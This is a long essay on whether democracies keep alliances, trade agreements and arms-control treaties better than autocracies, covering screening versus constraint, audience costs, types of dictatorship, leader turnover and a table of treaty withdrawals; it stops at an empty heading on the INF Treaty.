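Many scholars think that breaking a promise hurts a democratic leader more at home than it hurts a dictator. A leader who foresees this has a reason to promise less. Chiba, Johnson and Leeds (2015), in *Careful Commitments*, tested this idea on 536 military alliances formed between 1815 and 2003, all those in a standard dataset except pure non-aggression pacts. They expected democracies to prefer alliances that left them more freedom to stay out of a war.

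The least demanding kind of alliance obliges its members only to consult each other in a crisis. Britain and France made such an agreement in 1912. Their military staffs planned to fight together, but the two governments stated in the agreement that neither was committed to doing so. About a third of the alliances that Chiba and colleagues studied required only consultation. After allowing for wartime, outside threats, the number of members and how similar their interests were, they estimated that the probability of an alliance being of this kind was 0.20 when no members were democracies, 0.35 when half were and 0.55 when all were.

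Democracies were also more careful when they promised to fight. Of the 260 alliances that included a promise of defence, 45 percent limited it to particular enemies, places or circumstances, and alliances with more democratic members were more likely to set such limits. In the Southeast Asia treaty of 1954, for example, the United States promised to fight only against "communist aggression", so it would not have to help Pakistan in a war with India. Democracies were not avoiding alliances altogether, since the share of democracies in a group of states had no clear effect on whether the group formed one.

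These results fit the idea that leaders foresee the consequences of breaking a treaty, but they do not prove it, because the data record the terms that every member accepted and the terms each government wanted are mostly unknown. Democratic leaders may also have preferred consultation because their legislatures insisted on deciding whether to go to war. Either way, the pattern helps to explain an old disagreement. Leeds found that democracies were less likely to violate their alliance commitments in wartime, while Gartzke and Gleditsch found them less reliable. Leeds counted only wars in which the treaty required a member to fight. Gartzke and Gleditsch's main analysis counted any war involving an ally, so democracies looked unreliable when they stayed out of wars their treaties did not cover.

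Restrictions on weapons can contain similar protections, such as withdrawal clauses, high thresholds and exceptions like the one Clinton wanted for Korea in the landmine treaty. Before the test-ban treaty was finished, he also announced that he would be prepared to leave it if the United States could no longer certify an essential nuclear weapon as safe and reliable without testing. Such conditions may irritate a partner, but they show which commitments the government thinks it can keep.

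### Why a good record can mislead

An invented example shows how misleading the selection effect can be. Suppose there are 100 democracies and 100 autocracies, and 60 in each group would refrain from building some weapon with or without a treaty. All of these sign. Of the others, 5 democracies and 25 autocracies sign and then build the weapon anyway. The remaining states build it without signing.

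| | Democracies | Autocracies |
|---|---|---|
| Sign and comply | 60 | 60 |
| Sign and cheat | 5 | 25 |
| Do not sign, build the weapon | 35 | 15 |
| Compliance among signatories | 60 of 65, or 92% | 60 of 85, or 71% |
| States showing restraint | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 |

Equal numbers of democracies and non-democracies refrain from building the weapon, and all of them would have done so without the treaty. Looking only at who signed the treaty would wrongly suggest that democracies are much more restrained or that the treaty constrains them more.

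The signatures are still useful to other governments. Before a country signs, a partner who knows only whether it is a democracy or an autocracy should put the chance of restraint at 60 percent. A signature raises that to 92 percent for a democracy but only 71 percent for an autocracy, because unwilling autocracies are more likely to sign than unwilling democracies. Chiba and colleagues describe something similar in human rights. The United States has been reluctant to sign some agreements that its policies already satisfy, while governments with less to fear from a breach sign readily and then commit serious violations.

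The compliance rate would also be a poor way to detect a treaty that did work. Suppose ten more unwilling democracies sign and then comply because their leaders fear the political consequences of cheating. Compliance among democratic signatories rises only from 92 to 93 percent (70 of 75), although the number of democracies showing restraint has risen from 60 to 70. To detect that effect, a researcher would have to know what the ten would have done without the treaty.

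### Separating screening from constraint

Scholars say that a treaty screens states when the willing ones join and the unwilling stay out, and constrains them when it changes how members behave. *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) responds to scholars who had found that states usually comply with treaties and concluded that enforcement was largely unnecessary. The paper compares that inference to judging school orchestras by counting their mistakes. An orchestra that rehearses less can avoid mistakes by choosing easier music, so the count means little unless one also considers how difficult the pieces are.

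They proposed measuring a treaty's difficulty by its depth, which is how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. They illustrated this with a model of two countries that each charge a 100 percent tariff. Both gain from cutting tariffs together, but as the agreed cut gets larger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating. The only penalty for cheating is that the other country raises its own tariffs again for a time. With the values they assumed, two periods of this punishment were enough to sustain a 5 percent cut, but even permanent punishment could not sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent.

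By this measure, the 1963 test ban was fairly shallow for the United States and the Soviet Union, so their compliance is weak evidence that either would have honoured a ban on all tests. A fair comparison of democracies and autocracies would have to use treaties of similar depth, but depth is hard to measure because nobody can observe what a state would have done without the treaty. The same difficulty affects the Non-Proliferation Treaty's record, because many of the states that joined did not want nuclear weapons.

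The best-known attempt to measure the two effects separately concerns Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding treaty. Governments that accept it promise not to restrict payments abroad for imports and other current transactions. In 2000 Beth Simmons estimated that accepting it made a government up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose such restrictions. Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, re-examined her data, which cover up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. Among countries that eventually signed, the share with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 percent about four years before signing. Von Stein thought that some unmeasured quality, such as a real commitment to open markets, had led governments both to lift their restrictions and to sign.

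Von Stein's statistical model estimated whether a country would sign the treaty and, separately for signatories and non-signatories, whether it would restrict payments. The model allowed the unexplained parts of these decisions to be correlated. For signatories, the correlation was about −0.53, which means that the hidden factors that made countries more likely to sign also made them less likely to restrict payments. After correcting for this, von Stein found that the treaty made signatories 13 percent less likely to restrict payments in their first year of open policy and had almost no effect after that.

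Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that if breaking a treaty has serious consequences, this should both discourage governments that don't intend to comply from signing and restrain those that sign when they are later tempted to break it. They added that governments may lift restrictions early because they plan to sign, in which case the treaty is partly responsible for the earlier change. Von Stein had considered this and doubted it, partly because countries behaved better in the year they signed than in the years that followed, and that decline would have damaged any reputation they were trying to build.

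Simmons and Hopkins also showed that most of the gap between the two estimates came from changes in the model other than the correction for hidden factors. Removing that correction alone from von Stein's model raised the estimated first-year effect only from about 10 points to 14. They then matched between 42 and 47 of the signatories with periods in which a country had not signed but was similar in past restrictions, income, trade and other traits. The year after signing, signatories were 24 points less likely to impose restrictions, with a plausible range of 4 to 43. Matching works only if the matched countries don't differ in some important way that nobody measured, and von Stein was worried about such differences. Simmons and Hopkins tried to reduce this problem by using a country's openness to foreign capital, membership of the world trade system and level of democracy as signs of its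 political will.

This exchange gives some reason to think treaties can constrain governments, but little reason to think they constrain democracies more. Neither side estimated the effect separately for democracies and autocracies, and when Simmons and Hopkins reran the original model of which countries sign, democracy had no clear influence. The IMF also did much of the screening, since its staff usually urged a country to accept Article VIII only after the country had lifted most of its restrictions. The Biological Weapons Convention had no similar body that could have kept the Soviet Union out.

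## What a leader pays for breaking a promise

The dispute over the IMF's Article VIII did not settle whether treaties bind democracies more tightly than other states. The usual argument that they do is that voters punish a leader who breaks the country's word. Political scientists first developed this idea to explain why some threats are believable, and later applied it to treaties.

### From threats to promises

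*Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon, 1994) models a crisis as a contest of endurance between two governments. At each moment a leader can attack, back down or escalate. A leader who backs down incurs an audience cost at home, which grows as the public confrontation goes on.

Suppose a president threatens war unless a neighbouring country withdraws its troops from disputed land. Anyone can make a threat, so the neighbour doesn't know whether he means it. But if he repeats it on television for three weeks, retreating will make him look weak or foolish. A president who was bluffing would probably have stopped sooner, so the neighbour has more reason to believe him. In Fearon's model, the side with the stronger domestic audience is always less likely to back down. Fearon gave democracies as the example of such a side and suggested that they can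 signal their intentions more credibly than authoritarian states can.

Evidence that voters punish empty threats is only weak evidence that they would punish a leader for violating a restriction on a dangerous technology. A leader who breaks a treaty also goes back on a public commitment, but the violation may be secret. A president who makes a threat and then does nothing fails in front of everyone, whereas a government can break a ban on germ weapons in a laboratory that no outsider ever visits. The public may also feel differently about the two failures, because backing down looks weak, while breaking an arms limit gives the country a weapon and may look strong. Indians celebrated their country's nuclear tests in 1998. India had never signed a treaty against underground testing, but a signature seems unlikely to have turned the celebrations into protests.

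### When cheating pays

A simple rule shows what matters. A leader breaks a restriction when

G > p × (A + E)

Here G is what the leader gains from breaking the promise, A is the penalty at home, and E is the penalty abroad, all in the same units. The chance that those able to punish him learn of the breach is p. If he has a 50 percent chance of getting caught and the penalties total 10, his expected loss is 5, so he cheats for any gain above 5.

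The values in this table are invented. In the one-party state, senior colleagues can punish the leader as severely as voters can in the democracy, but breaches are easier to hide. In the personalist regime, almost nobody at home can punish the leader.

| | p | A | E | Leader cheats if G is above | Same, with inspections (p = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democracy | 0.8 | 12 | 4 | 12.8 | 14.4 |
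| One-party state | 0.3 | 12 | 4 | 4.8 | 14.4 |
| Personalist regime | 0.3 | 1 | 4 | 1.5 | 4.5 |

If the gain is 4, only the personalist ruler cheats. If it is 14, all three do, so a large enough military advantage would make regime type irrelevant. If inspections raise p to 0.9, the democracy and the one-party state comply even when the gain is 14. The personalist ruler then complies at 4 but still cheats at 14.

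In this example, all of the democracy's advantage over the one-party state comes from openness, and good inspections eliminate it. The democracy would do worse if its voters did not mind the breach. A would then be 0, and the democratic leader would cheat for any gain above 3.2, while the one-party leader would still need a gain above 4.8. So whether democracies are more reliable depends on how large A is for this kind of promise, and on whether A is smaller in dictatorships.

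### Whether voters punish

Audience costs are difficult to measure by watching what happens to leaders. If the costs are high, most leaders keep their promises, and the few who break them may be those who expected to get away with it. *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (Tomz 2007) avoided this problem by using experiments inside opinion surveys, which provided the first direct evidence that the costs exist.

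In his basic experiment, Tomz told American adults about a country that invades its neighbour. Some respondents read that the president stayed out of the conflict. Others read that he threatened to use force, that the invasion continued, and that he then did nothing. American troops stayed home in both stories, so any difference in approval must come from the empty threat. Disapproval was about 16 percentage points higher when the president had made the threat. Tomz found these audience costs under a wide range of conditions, and they were larger when the president escalated further before backing down.

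A fall of that size would worry most presidents. But a neutral narrator told the respondents about the empty threat as a certain fact, and no politician defended it. In terms of the rule, the experiment sets p at 1 and measures A.

A restriction is usually a promise not to do something, so a better test would have a leader promise restraint and then act. *Commitment and Consistency in Audience Costs Theory*, a 2015 article by Jack Levy and colleagues, argues that if the public cares about consistency, it should also punish a leader who promises to stay out of a conflict and then goes in. Its survey experiment, which builds on Tomz's, suggests that people do think less of such leaders. This is closer to breaking an arms treaty than an empty threat is, but the two cases still differ. Sending troops into a war endangers the country's own soldiers, which building a forbidden weapon usually doesn't,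 so people have a reason to object that is unrelated to the promise.

In a survey experiment on trade published in 2014, Stephen Chaudoin told some respondents that a trade policy would violate an international agreement. People without firm opinions on trade reacted to this information, while those with firm opinions hardly did, whichever side they were on. If arms control works the same way, the penalty for a breach will come mainly from people who have not made up their minds about the weapon. When the subject is obscure, there are probably many such people, but they are also less likely to hear about the breach.

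A government can also avoid some of the punishment by disputing the accusation. In survey experiments on military aggression and human rights abuses, Americans were less willing to punish a foreign government when it denied the charge or claimed that the rule did not apply to what it had done. A rebuttal from an international organisation fully cancelled the effect of the denial, but was less effective against the claim that the rule did not apply. Governments can easily make that claim about dangerous technologies, because research on defences against germ weapons can involve making the germs, and the Biological Weapons Convention permits work with germs for protective purposes. These experiments tested punishment by foreigners, but a government could try the same arguments on its own citizens.

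### A promise and an alarm

The best-developed theory of how an agreement can help voters control a leader comes from trade. *Why Democracies Cooperate More* (Mansfield, Milner and Rosendorff, 2002) assumes a leader who cares nothing for the public's welfare. He wants high tariffs because he can profit from the revenue or from favours from the industries they protect. The typical voter wants lower tariffs. Voters can see prices change but can't tell exactly why, because prices depend on both the leader's policy and shocks to the world economy.

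Since voters can't separate the two causes, they re-elect the leader if they are doing well enough and vote him out otherwise. A leader who kept tariffs moderate can therefore lose office through bad luck. Voters have little reason to believe him if he says he isn't to blame, because he could quietly reverse any policy he announced.

A trade agreement helps a leader because it is what Mansfield and colleagues call "both a promise and an alarm". He promises lower barriers, and if he raises them, the other members or the organisation that monitors the agreement will complain in public. Few voters read the World Trade Organization's reports on its members' policies, but a foreign government's accusation of cheating is more newsworthy than a change in a tariff schedule. If the economy turns bad and nobody complains, voters can infer that their leader probably didn't cause it. Reassuring voters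 in this way matters more to a leader the more his job depends on elections, so we would expect democratic leaders to sign more trade agreements.

Mansfield and colleagues tested the prediction on preferential trade agreements formed since the Second World War. Members of these agreements give one another better access to their markets than outsiders get. Democracies were about twice as likely as autocracies to enter such an agreement, and pairs of democracies were roughly four times as likely as pairs of autocracies.

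The result concerns willingness to sign and provides little direct evidence about who complies. It also differs from what Chiba, Johnson and Leeds found for military alliances. Having more democracies in a group had no clear effect on whether the group formed an alliance, but it made the promises more limited. Audience costs can explain both results. A trade agreement protects a democratic leader from unfair blame, while a promise to fight may force the leader to choose between fighting an unpopular war and breaking the promise.

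Arms restrictions can work like trade agreements if voters want the limit more than their leader does. The 1963 test ban roughly fitted this description where fallout was concerned, and American sensors would have detected a Soviet test in the atmosphere. The model doesn't apply when voters want the forbidden thing more than the leader does, and Mansfield and colleagues say they do not deal with the equivalent case in trade. Violations of arms agreements are also harder to detect, because a secret weapon hurts nobody until the country that built it uses or reveals it, whereas a tariff increase hurts foreign exporters, who notice at once and complain.

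### The laws of war

James Morrow's 2007 study of compliance with the laws of war provides evidence on limits that put states at a military disadvantage. He compared states' conduct in twentieth-century wars with the treaties they had ratified on subjects such as prisoners of war, the treatment of civilians, and chemical and biological weapons.

Democracies that had ratified a treaty violated its terms less than democracies that had not, but ratification made no clear difference for non-democracies. We would expect this pattern if leaders face audience costs, and it appears where cheating can save a country's own soldiers. But it could also come from screening, if democracies are choosier than dictatorships about which treaties they ratify.

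Morrow also found that states tended to treat the enemy as the enemy treated them, especially when both had ratified the relevant treaty. The fear of retaliation belongs in E, and retaliation hurts a dictator's army as much as a democracy's. This fear should help keep dictatorships to agreements about conduct on the battlefield, where the injured side knows immediately what has happened and can respond in kind. It is less likely to prevent cheating on a ban on developing a weapon, because by the time the other side finds out, the cheating state may have an advantage that makes retaliation difficult.

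### Doubts about the theory

In 2011 Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard looked for audience costs in international crises since 1945 and found hardly any. In the few cases where the costs played a secondary part, the public had wanted tough action before the leader made any threat.

"The Cost of Empty Threats: A Penny, Not a Pound" (Snyder and Borghard, 2011) gives four reasons to doubt the theory that a democratic leader's public threats are credible because voters would punish the leader for backing down. Leaders seldom make threats that leave them no way out, because they think it imprudent. The public cares more about what a policy achieves than about whether it matches the leader's earlier words. It also cares about national honour and the country's reputation for firmness whether or not the leader has made a threat. Authoritarian governments that receive democratic threats don't interpret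 them in the way the theory requires.

The objection that leaders avoid clear commitments applies only partly to treaties, which are written down and may state exactly how many missiles or how much enriched uranium a country can have. Leaders can still ask for exceptions and vague wording, as democracies apparently do in alliances. The objection that people care more about the policy itself than about the broken promise is probably stronger for treaties than for threats, because Chaudoin found this pattern in trade and because voters will often believe that the weapon makes them safer.

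The point about authoritarian governments matters most for agreements between rivals. Even if American voters would punish a president for cheating, this reassures leaders in Beijing only if they believe it. If they think other issues decide American elections, they will set A near zero when they assess Washington's promises. They would then have to rely on inspections and their own ability to retaliate, as Washington would when assessing Beijing's promises.

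Snyder and Borghard's evidence can't settle how large audience costs are, because if leaders fear these costs, as the theory holds, they will rarely incur them. The survey experiments avoid this problem but use imaginary events. Together, the two kinds of evidence suggest that the penalty is real but modest, and that a leader can survive it when the public likes the result.

### Who can punish a dictator

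In Fearon's theory, the audience includes rival ministers and politburos (the small committees that run communist parties) as well as voters. Jessica Weeks took up this point in 2008 and argued that scholars had underestimated how insecure many dictators are.

She described removing a leader as a coordination problem. An official who wants the leader gone will act only if he expects enough others to join him. If they do, he keeps his influence and gets a better leader, but if they don't, he may go to prison or be shot. Officials' ability to find out what their colleagues think depends on who controls the secret police. A leader can also appoint officials who owe him everything, and they have less reason to act because they are likely to fall with him.

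The Soviet Union had both kinds of regime within a generation. Stalin controlled the secret police and could arrest or kill officials as he liked. After his death, the Communist Party took away much of the police's power to try and sentence people, and Khrushchev never had a force of his own. Before his colleagues removed him in 1964, they secured the cooperation of the KGB and of majorities in the party's leading bodies. He did not learn of the plan in time to punish them, and nearly all the top officials kept their jobs afterwards. The Argentine military junta also removed three of its presidents between 1976 and 1983. Saddam Hussein, by contrast, gave top offices to relatives and loyal associates who had little to gain from his fall.

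Weeks then used data on military disputes between states to re-examine the statistical evidence that democracies make more credible threats. Earlier studies had grouped all autocracies together. Once she separated them, democracies did no better than most kinds of autocracy at getting opponents to take their threats seriously. They did do better than personalist regimes, certain monarchies and unstable dictatorships. New democracies also lacked credibility, because foreigners can't yet tell whether politicians there will follow the rules for removing a leader.

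Weeks argued that a leader can hardly hide a failed threat from the people inside his own regime, even without a free press. The same may be true of many treaty violations. If senior colleagues in the invented one-party state always found out about a breach, while foreigners still had only a 0.3 chance of finding out, the leader would expect to lose 12 at home and an average of 1.2 abroad. He would then keep his promise unless breaking it gained him more than 13.2, a slightly higher threshold than the democratic leader's.

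That holds only if the colleagues disapprove. They may have approved the secret programme themselves, and they may benefit from the weapon more directly than ordinary citizens do. If so, A is zero, and the leader will cheat for any gain above 1.2. Khrushchev's career illustrates how an elite that punishes weakness may not punish cheating. After he withdrew Soviet missiles from Cuba in 1962, Western newspapers reported that he faced criticism at home for it. But his armed forces had been asking him to end the moratorium on nuclear testing before he did so in 1961.

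### Which dictators break treaties

Chyzh (2014), in *Can you trust a dictator*, extended the comparison to international treaties, using a model that accounts for each government choosing what to sign based on what it expects the other to do. She too divided autocracies into types. Those led by a "boss", scholars' term for a personalist leader who rules through a political party, were more likely than democracies to enter agreements and less likely to comply with them. The other types differed little or not at all from democracies in either respect.

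This supports part of Weeks's argument and extends it to promises. It also suggests that earlier studies may have found a democratic advantage largely because they grouped bosses with other autocrats. But Chyzh's exception is narrower than Weeks's. Weeks's reasoning implies that a general who rules personally through the army would also be a poor partner, because he has few colleagues who can restrain him, yet Chyzh found the problem only among bosses. Her result also describes treaties in general, most of which do not require a government to give up military power. A party committee that values its country's reputation in trade might still accept cheating on weapons.

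For a foreign government assessing China, this implies that the balance of power inside the Communist Party matters more than the absence of elections. On this view, Hu Jintao was more likely to keep his word than Xi Jinping is, to the extent that Xi has freed himself from his colleagues' control.

Governments of every type were more likely to sign an agreement with one of Chyzh's bosses than with a democracy, but less likely to comply with it. So a democracy's compliance depends partly on its partner. Kovac, Dothan and Spruk (2026), in *Compliance with International Law in a Dynamic Equilibrium*, describe a similar pattern in which democracies tend to comply with international law in dealings with each other, but compliance is much less likely when either side is an autocracy. Democracies' record with one another may therefore overstate how well they would keep an agreement with China or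 Russia.

Public opinion may contribute to this. Democracy Without Borders' *How the rise of autocracies is reshaping global governance*, which summarises a policy brief of May 2026, reports that citizens of democracies are more willing to back cooperation with other democracies. When an agreement runs into trouble, they excuse a democratic partner more readily and judge an autocratic one more harshly for the same behaviour. Harsher judgment raises E for an autocracy considering cheating, which should help deter it, but it also makes an innocent mistake by the autocracy more likely to wreck the agreement. Voters who distrust the other side may also forgive their own leader for breaking a promise to it, which would lower A in the agreements that matter most. Democracy Without Borders also reports that public support for cooperation rises sharply when it serves concrete security or economic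 interests.

### The officials who carry out treaties

Leaders rely on officials to help implement treaties. In *Regime Type and State Compliance in International Cooperation*, Schmid, Tallberg and Koliev set out to ask 2,000 senior bureaucrats how much they want their governments to comply with treaties. The officials work in ten policy areas and come from ten countries, including democracies and autocracies, in Europe, Africa, Asia and the Americas. Each official sees invented treaties that vary in subject, the values they represent, how they are enforced, and how well other democracies and autocracies comply with them. Because these features vary independently, the researchers can estimate how much each one changes an official's support for compliance.

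No results from the survey have appeared yet. Schmid's *Curriculum Vitae* (2026), dated January, lists the project as work in progress with only an analysis plan available. Stockholm University's web page for the larger project it belongs to, *Research project Democracy, Autocracy, and International Cooperation (DEMCOOP)*, did not include the survey among its publications in October 2026. Scholars who met for that larger project in May 2025 observed that autocracies seem to cooperate more than earlier theories would suggest.

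Schmid and colleagues expect officials in democracies to favour compliance more than officials in autocracies do, especially for treaties about social and political reform. They expect a smaller difference for technical agreements that respect each state's autonomy and that most other autocracies obey. Common safety standards for laboratories could easily be such an agreement. A ban enforced by foreign inspectors would also be technical, but it would intrude on the state's autonomy, so it is unclear whether the researchers would expect a smaller difference there.

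## Whether restrictions survive a change of government

A leader may keep a promise for fear that voters will punish him for breaking it (an "audience cost"), but this fear does much less to bind his successor, who didn't make the promise and may have won office by attacking the agreement. In March 2015, while the Obama administration was negotiating limits on Iran's nuclear programme, 47 Republican senators published a letter warning Iran's leaders that the next president could revoke a deal "with the stroke of a pen". Obama concluded the deal that July, and Donald Trump withdrew from it in May 2018.

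Alexis de Tocqueville already thought democracies were ill-suited to foreign policy, partly because they change leaders so often. Ashley Leeds, who co-wrote *Careful Commitments*, recalls his view in Rice University's *New Rice book*. She and several colleagues have spent years testing whether he was right, mostly by studying military alliances.

### New leaders and new supporters

A change of leader matters most when power passes to people with different supporters. When John Major replaced Margaret Thatcher as British prime minister in 1990, he led the same party and relied on much the same voters, whereas Tony Blair relied on different supporters when he replaced Major in 1997. Leeds, Michaela Mattes and Naoko Matsumura built a dataset called CHISOLS to separate these cases. It classifies changes of leader by whether the new leader depends on different groups in society from the predecessor,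 according to the QoG Institute, a research centre in Gothenburg. The data cover 2,412 leaders of 169 countries between 1919 and 2008, according to Rice University's *New data provides insight into foreign-policy changes during leadership transition* (2016).

Elections fairly often change who supports the government, but the new supporters tend to resemble the old ones. In an interview titled *Why U.S. Foreign Policy Is More Consistent Than Is Generally Assumed*, Mattes (2023) explains that a leader who needs the support of about half the electorate will share many supporters with a predecessor who needed the same, and that both have reason to court voters in the middle. A military ruler, by contrast, may depend on a few officers, and his successor on entirely different ones.

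Other institutions can also obstruct a democratic leader who wants a change. In 2017 a South African court ruled that the government could not leave the International Criminal Court without parliament's approval, and the country is still a member. After becoming president of the Philippines in 2016, Rodrigo Duterte announced that he would move the country away from the United States. He failed, which Mattes attributes partly to a bureaucracy that had grown used to the alliance. But no institution stopped him from taking the Philippines out of the International Criminal Court in 2019.

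American institutions constrain a president who wants to join a treaty far more than one who wants to leave. The Senate approved the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty by 88 votes to 2 but had no vote on leaving it. When 32 members of the House of Representatives sued in 2002 to stop the withdrawal, a federal judge dismissed the case. In 2019 Congress passed a law requiring 120 days' warning before the government gave notice of leaving the Open Skies Treaty, which let members fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another's territory. The Trump administration disregarded the law a few months later. Since December 2023 a statute has forbidden any president to leave NATO without a two-thirds vote of the Senate or an act of Congress, but no arms control treaty has comparable protection.

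Veto players make states slow both to adopt restrictions and to abandon them only where the people who can block entry can also block exit. In the United States, 34 senators can block ratification of a treaty, but the president can withdraw from one without the Senate's approval.

### How often, and how likely

Election frequency alone is a poor guide to whether an agreement will last, as an invented example shows. Suppose a democracy has a 20 percent chance each year of getting a governing coalition with different supporters, and such a coalition has a 10 percent chance of leaving a particular agreement. The chance of exit is then 0.2 × 0.1, or 2 percent a year, and the agreement has about an 82 percent chance (0.98^10) of lasting ten years. A dictatorship with only a 5 percent yearly chance of a new ruler is equally likely to stay in the agreement if a new ruler has a 40 percent chance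 of leaving.

| | Yearly chance of new coalition or ruler | Chance that the newcomer leaves | Yearly chance of exit | Agreement lasts ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democracy | 20% | 10% | 2% | 82% |
| Dictatorship | 5% | 40% | 2% | 82% |
| Polarised democracy | 20% | 30% | 6% | 54% |
| Party state with settled policy | 5% | 10% | 0.5% | 95% |

Agreements with a polarised democracy are more fragile because each new government is more likely to reverse what the last one did, not because elections are more frequent. Mattes worries about such reversals in the future, particularly where parties try to undo their rivals' work whether or not their own supporters benefit. She adds that a democracy whose leaders exclude voters and weaken the courts will also start to behave like an autocracy in this respect.

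The example assumes that only new governments leave. Suppose every government also has a 3 percent chance each year of leaving because the world has become more dangerous. The ten-year figure for the first two rows then falls from 82 to 60 percent. If the annual chance were 15 percent, how the state chooses its leaders would matter little.

### What alliances show

Alliances offer the best estimates of how often governments keep their promises, because researchers have dated and classified hundreds of them, but the results conflict. In *Why Democracies May Actually Be Less Reliable Allies* (2004), Erik Gartzke and Kristian Skrede Gleditsch argued that changing leaders and shifting majorities make democratic policy unstable. They found that democracies were less likely to fight beside an ally, but this may be largely because they counted wars that the treaties did not cover.

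Leeds, Mattes and Vogel tested the effect of turnover more directly in *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments* (2009). They studied when governments broke off alliances between pairs of states before their scheduled end, using alliances from 1919 to 2001. In non-democracies, early endings were more likely when a new leader with different supporters took office. Such changes happened often in democracies but had no effect on the probability of an early ending.

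Many alliances end without a violation, so counting every short one as a broken promise would be a mistake. Leeds and Savun (2006), in *Premature Alliance Termination*, traced 304 two-member alliances formed between 1816 and 1989. Only 34 percent ended in a violation. Another 25 percent ended when the members agreed to replace the alliance with a different one, 16 percent lapsed after serving their purpose, and 11 percent ended because an outside power had conquered a member. Leeds and Savun concluded that democracy makes violation less likely. They also found that alliances were more likely to end early after a member gained or lost power, changed its political system, faced a different level of threat or found new allies.

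Leeds and Mattes (2022), in *Domestic Interests, Democracy, and Foreign Policy Change*, extended the test to votes at the United Nations, economic sanctions and trade. Democracies were at least as steady as other states on alliances, votes and sanctions, and often steadier. On trade, however, democracies, like other states, were more likely to change course when a leader with new supporters took office. The result on UN votes is consistent with Smith (2016), *Leader Turnover, Institutions, and Voting at the UN General Assembly*, which found that new leaders were more likely to shift their country's alignment when they answered to a small group.

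That exception may matter more for technology than the rule does. Trade policy and limits on commercial technology both create obvious winners and losers at home, and parties compete for their votes. Few voters have a personal stake in a General Assembly resolution. If that explains the difference, a limit on biological weapons should survive an election more easily than a limit on a profitable industry. American presidents have reversed one another on climate agreements and on rules for AI.

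A government that expects to lose power can also make its commitments harder for a successor to undo. *Democratic Reliability, Precommitment of Successor Governments, and the Choice of Alliance Commitment* (Mattes 2012) examines alliances from 1945 to 2003. It finds that governments were more likely to bind later leaders with a defence pact, rather than just a promise to consult, when they expected to lose power soon and their likely successors held different views of the alliance, provided that the pact was not too burdensome. The equivalent for a weapon would be to destroy the stockpile and close the factory. Finland destroyed about a million landmines after it joined the mine ban, so a later government that wanted mines would have to make or buy them.

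### Quiet neighbourhoods

Nieman and Gibler (2023), in *Peaceful Neighborhoods and Democratic Differences*, doubt that democracy itself makes states more reliable allies. Democracies cluster in peaceful regions, above all in Western Europe, where alliances are rarely tested. Peace may also have helped to make those states democratic, because a country without dangerous neighbours has less need of a large army and a powerful ruler. Using alliance endings from 1920 to 2001, they estimated the influence of regime type and of the surrounding threat together. They report that reliability varied with the threat and that, once they accounted for it, democracies and other states were equally reliable. They give the example of France, which abandoned Czechoslovakia, a fellow democracy, in 1938. An earlier draft, by Gibler and Nieman (2019), reported that alliances meant to deter an attack were the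 least reliable of all.

Nieman and Gibler's argument could also explain the finding about supporters. A new government in a safe region has little reason to leave an alliance that requires almost nothing of it, whether or not a court or legislature would stop it. The findings do not refute one another. Leeds and her colleagues asked whether a change of supporters leads to an exit, Gartzke and Gleditsch asked which allies fought, and Nieman and Gibler asked what regional conditions the alliance had to survive. Nieman and Gibler's result is the most worrying for a treaty between rivals, since rivals by definition do not live in a safe region.

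Alliances are in one respect a poor model for limits on technology, because they become more useful as danger rises, even though they also become riskier to honour. A ban on a country's own weapons usually only becomes riskier to keep. For example, after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the threat from Russia led Finland both to join NATO in 2023 and to leave the treaty banning anti-personnel mines in January 2026.

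### The exits

The best-known exits from arms control come from three states.

| Agreement and state | Regime at the time | Date | Stated reason | Earlier breach by another party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty, United States | Democracy | Notice December 2001, effective June 2002 | Need for defences against terrorists and smaller hostile states | Not a stated ground. Moscow had admitted in 1989 that one radar broke the treaty, and later dismantled it |
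| Non-Proliferation Treaty, North Korea | Personalist dictatorship | Announced January 2003 | American threats and pressure from inspectors | North Korea accused Washington of breaking a separate 1994 deal. Inspectors had found North Korea itself in breach in 1993 |
| Conventional Armed Forces in Europe Treaty (limits on tanks, aircraft and other heavy weapons), Russia | Elections with growing authoritarian control in 2007, authoritarian by 2023 | Suspended December 2007, left November 2023 | NATO's expansion, and its members' refusal to ratify an updated version | Disputed. NATO members said that Russia had not kept promises to remove troops from Georgia and Moldova |
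| Iran nuclear deal, United States | Democracy | May 2018 | Limits that expired too soon and did not cover missiles | No. Inspectors had reported that Iran was keeping to the limits |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, United States | Democracy | Notice February 2019, effective August 2019 | A forbidden Russian missile | Yes, according to the United States and NATO. Russia denied it |
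| Open Skies Treaty, United States | Democracy | Notice May 2020, effective November 2020 | Russian limits on flights over Kaliningrad and near Georgia | Yes, according to the United States. Russia denied it |
| Open Skies Treaty, Russia | Authoritarian | Notice June 2021, effective December 2021 | The American exit, and fear that remaining members would share images with Washington | No. The United States had used its right to leave |
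| New START (limits on long-range nuclear weapons), Russia | Authoritarian | Suspended February 2023 | American support for Ukraine | Disputed. Russia objected to how the United States had converted some launchers and bombers |
| Test-ban ratification, Russia | Authoritarian | Revoked November 2023 | To match the United States, which never ratified | No. The treaty is not in force |

A list of exits is a poor measure of reliability, because it leaves out the treaties that states kept and those they never joined. China is not on the list, mainly because it has never accepted a treaty that limits the size of its arsenal. The list does show that exits are less closely tied to changes of leader than the standard worry about democracies implies.

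All four American exits took place under Republican presidents who had succeeded Democrats. Party turnover does not fully explain them, because Democrats did not reverse them after returning to office. Obama did not try to revive the ABM Treaty, and Joe Biden decided against returning to Open Skies and did not seek to restore the INF Treaty. Biden did negotiate to rejoin the Iran deal, but the talks failed.

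Russia reversed its position on two arms control treaties under the same leader. Vladimir Putin completed Russia's ratification of the test-ban treaty in 2000 and revoked it in 2023. He agreed to extend New START in 2021 and suspended Russia's participation two years later. His long tenure did not ensure continuity, because a ruler who cannot lose an election can still change his mind, and few people around him can object.

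### How the INF Treaty ended

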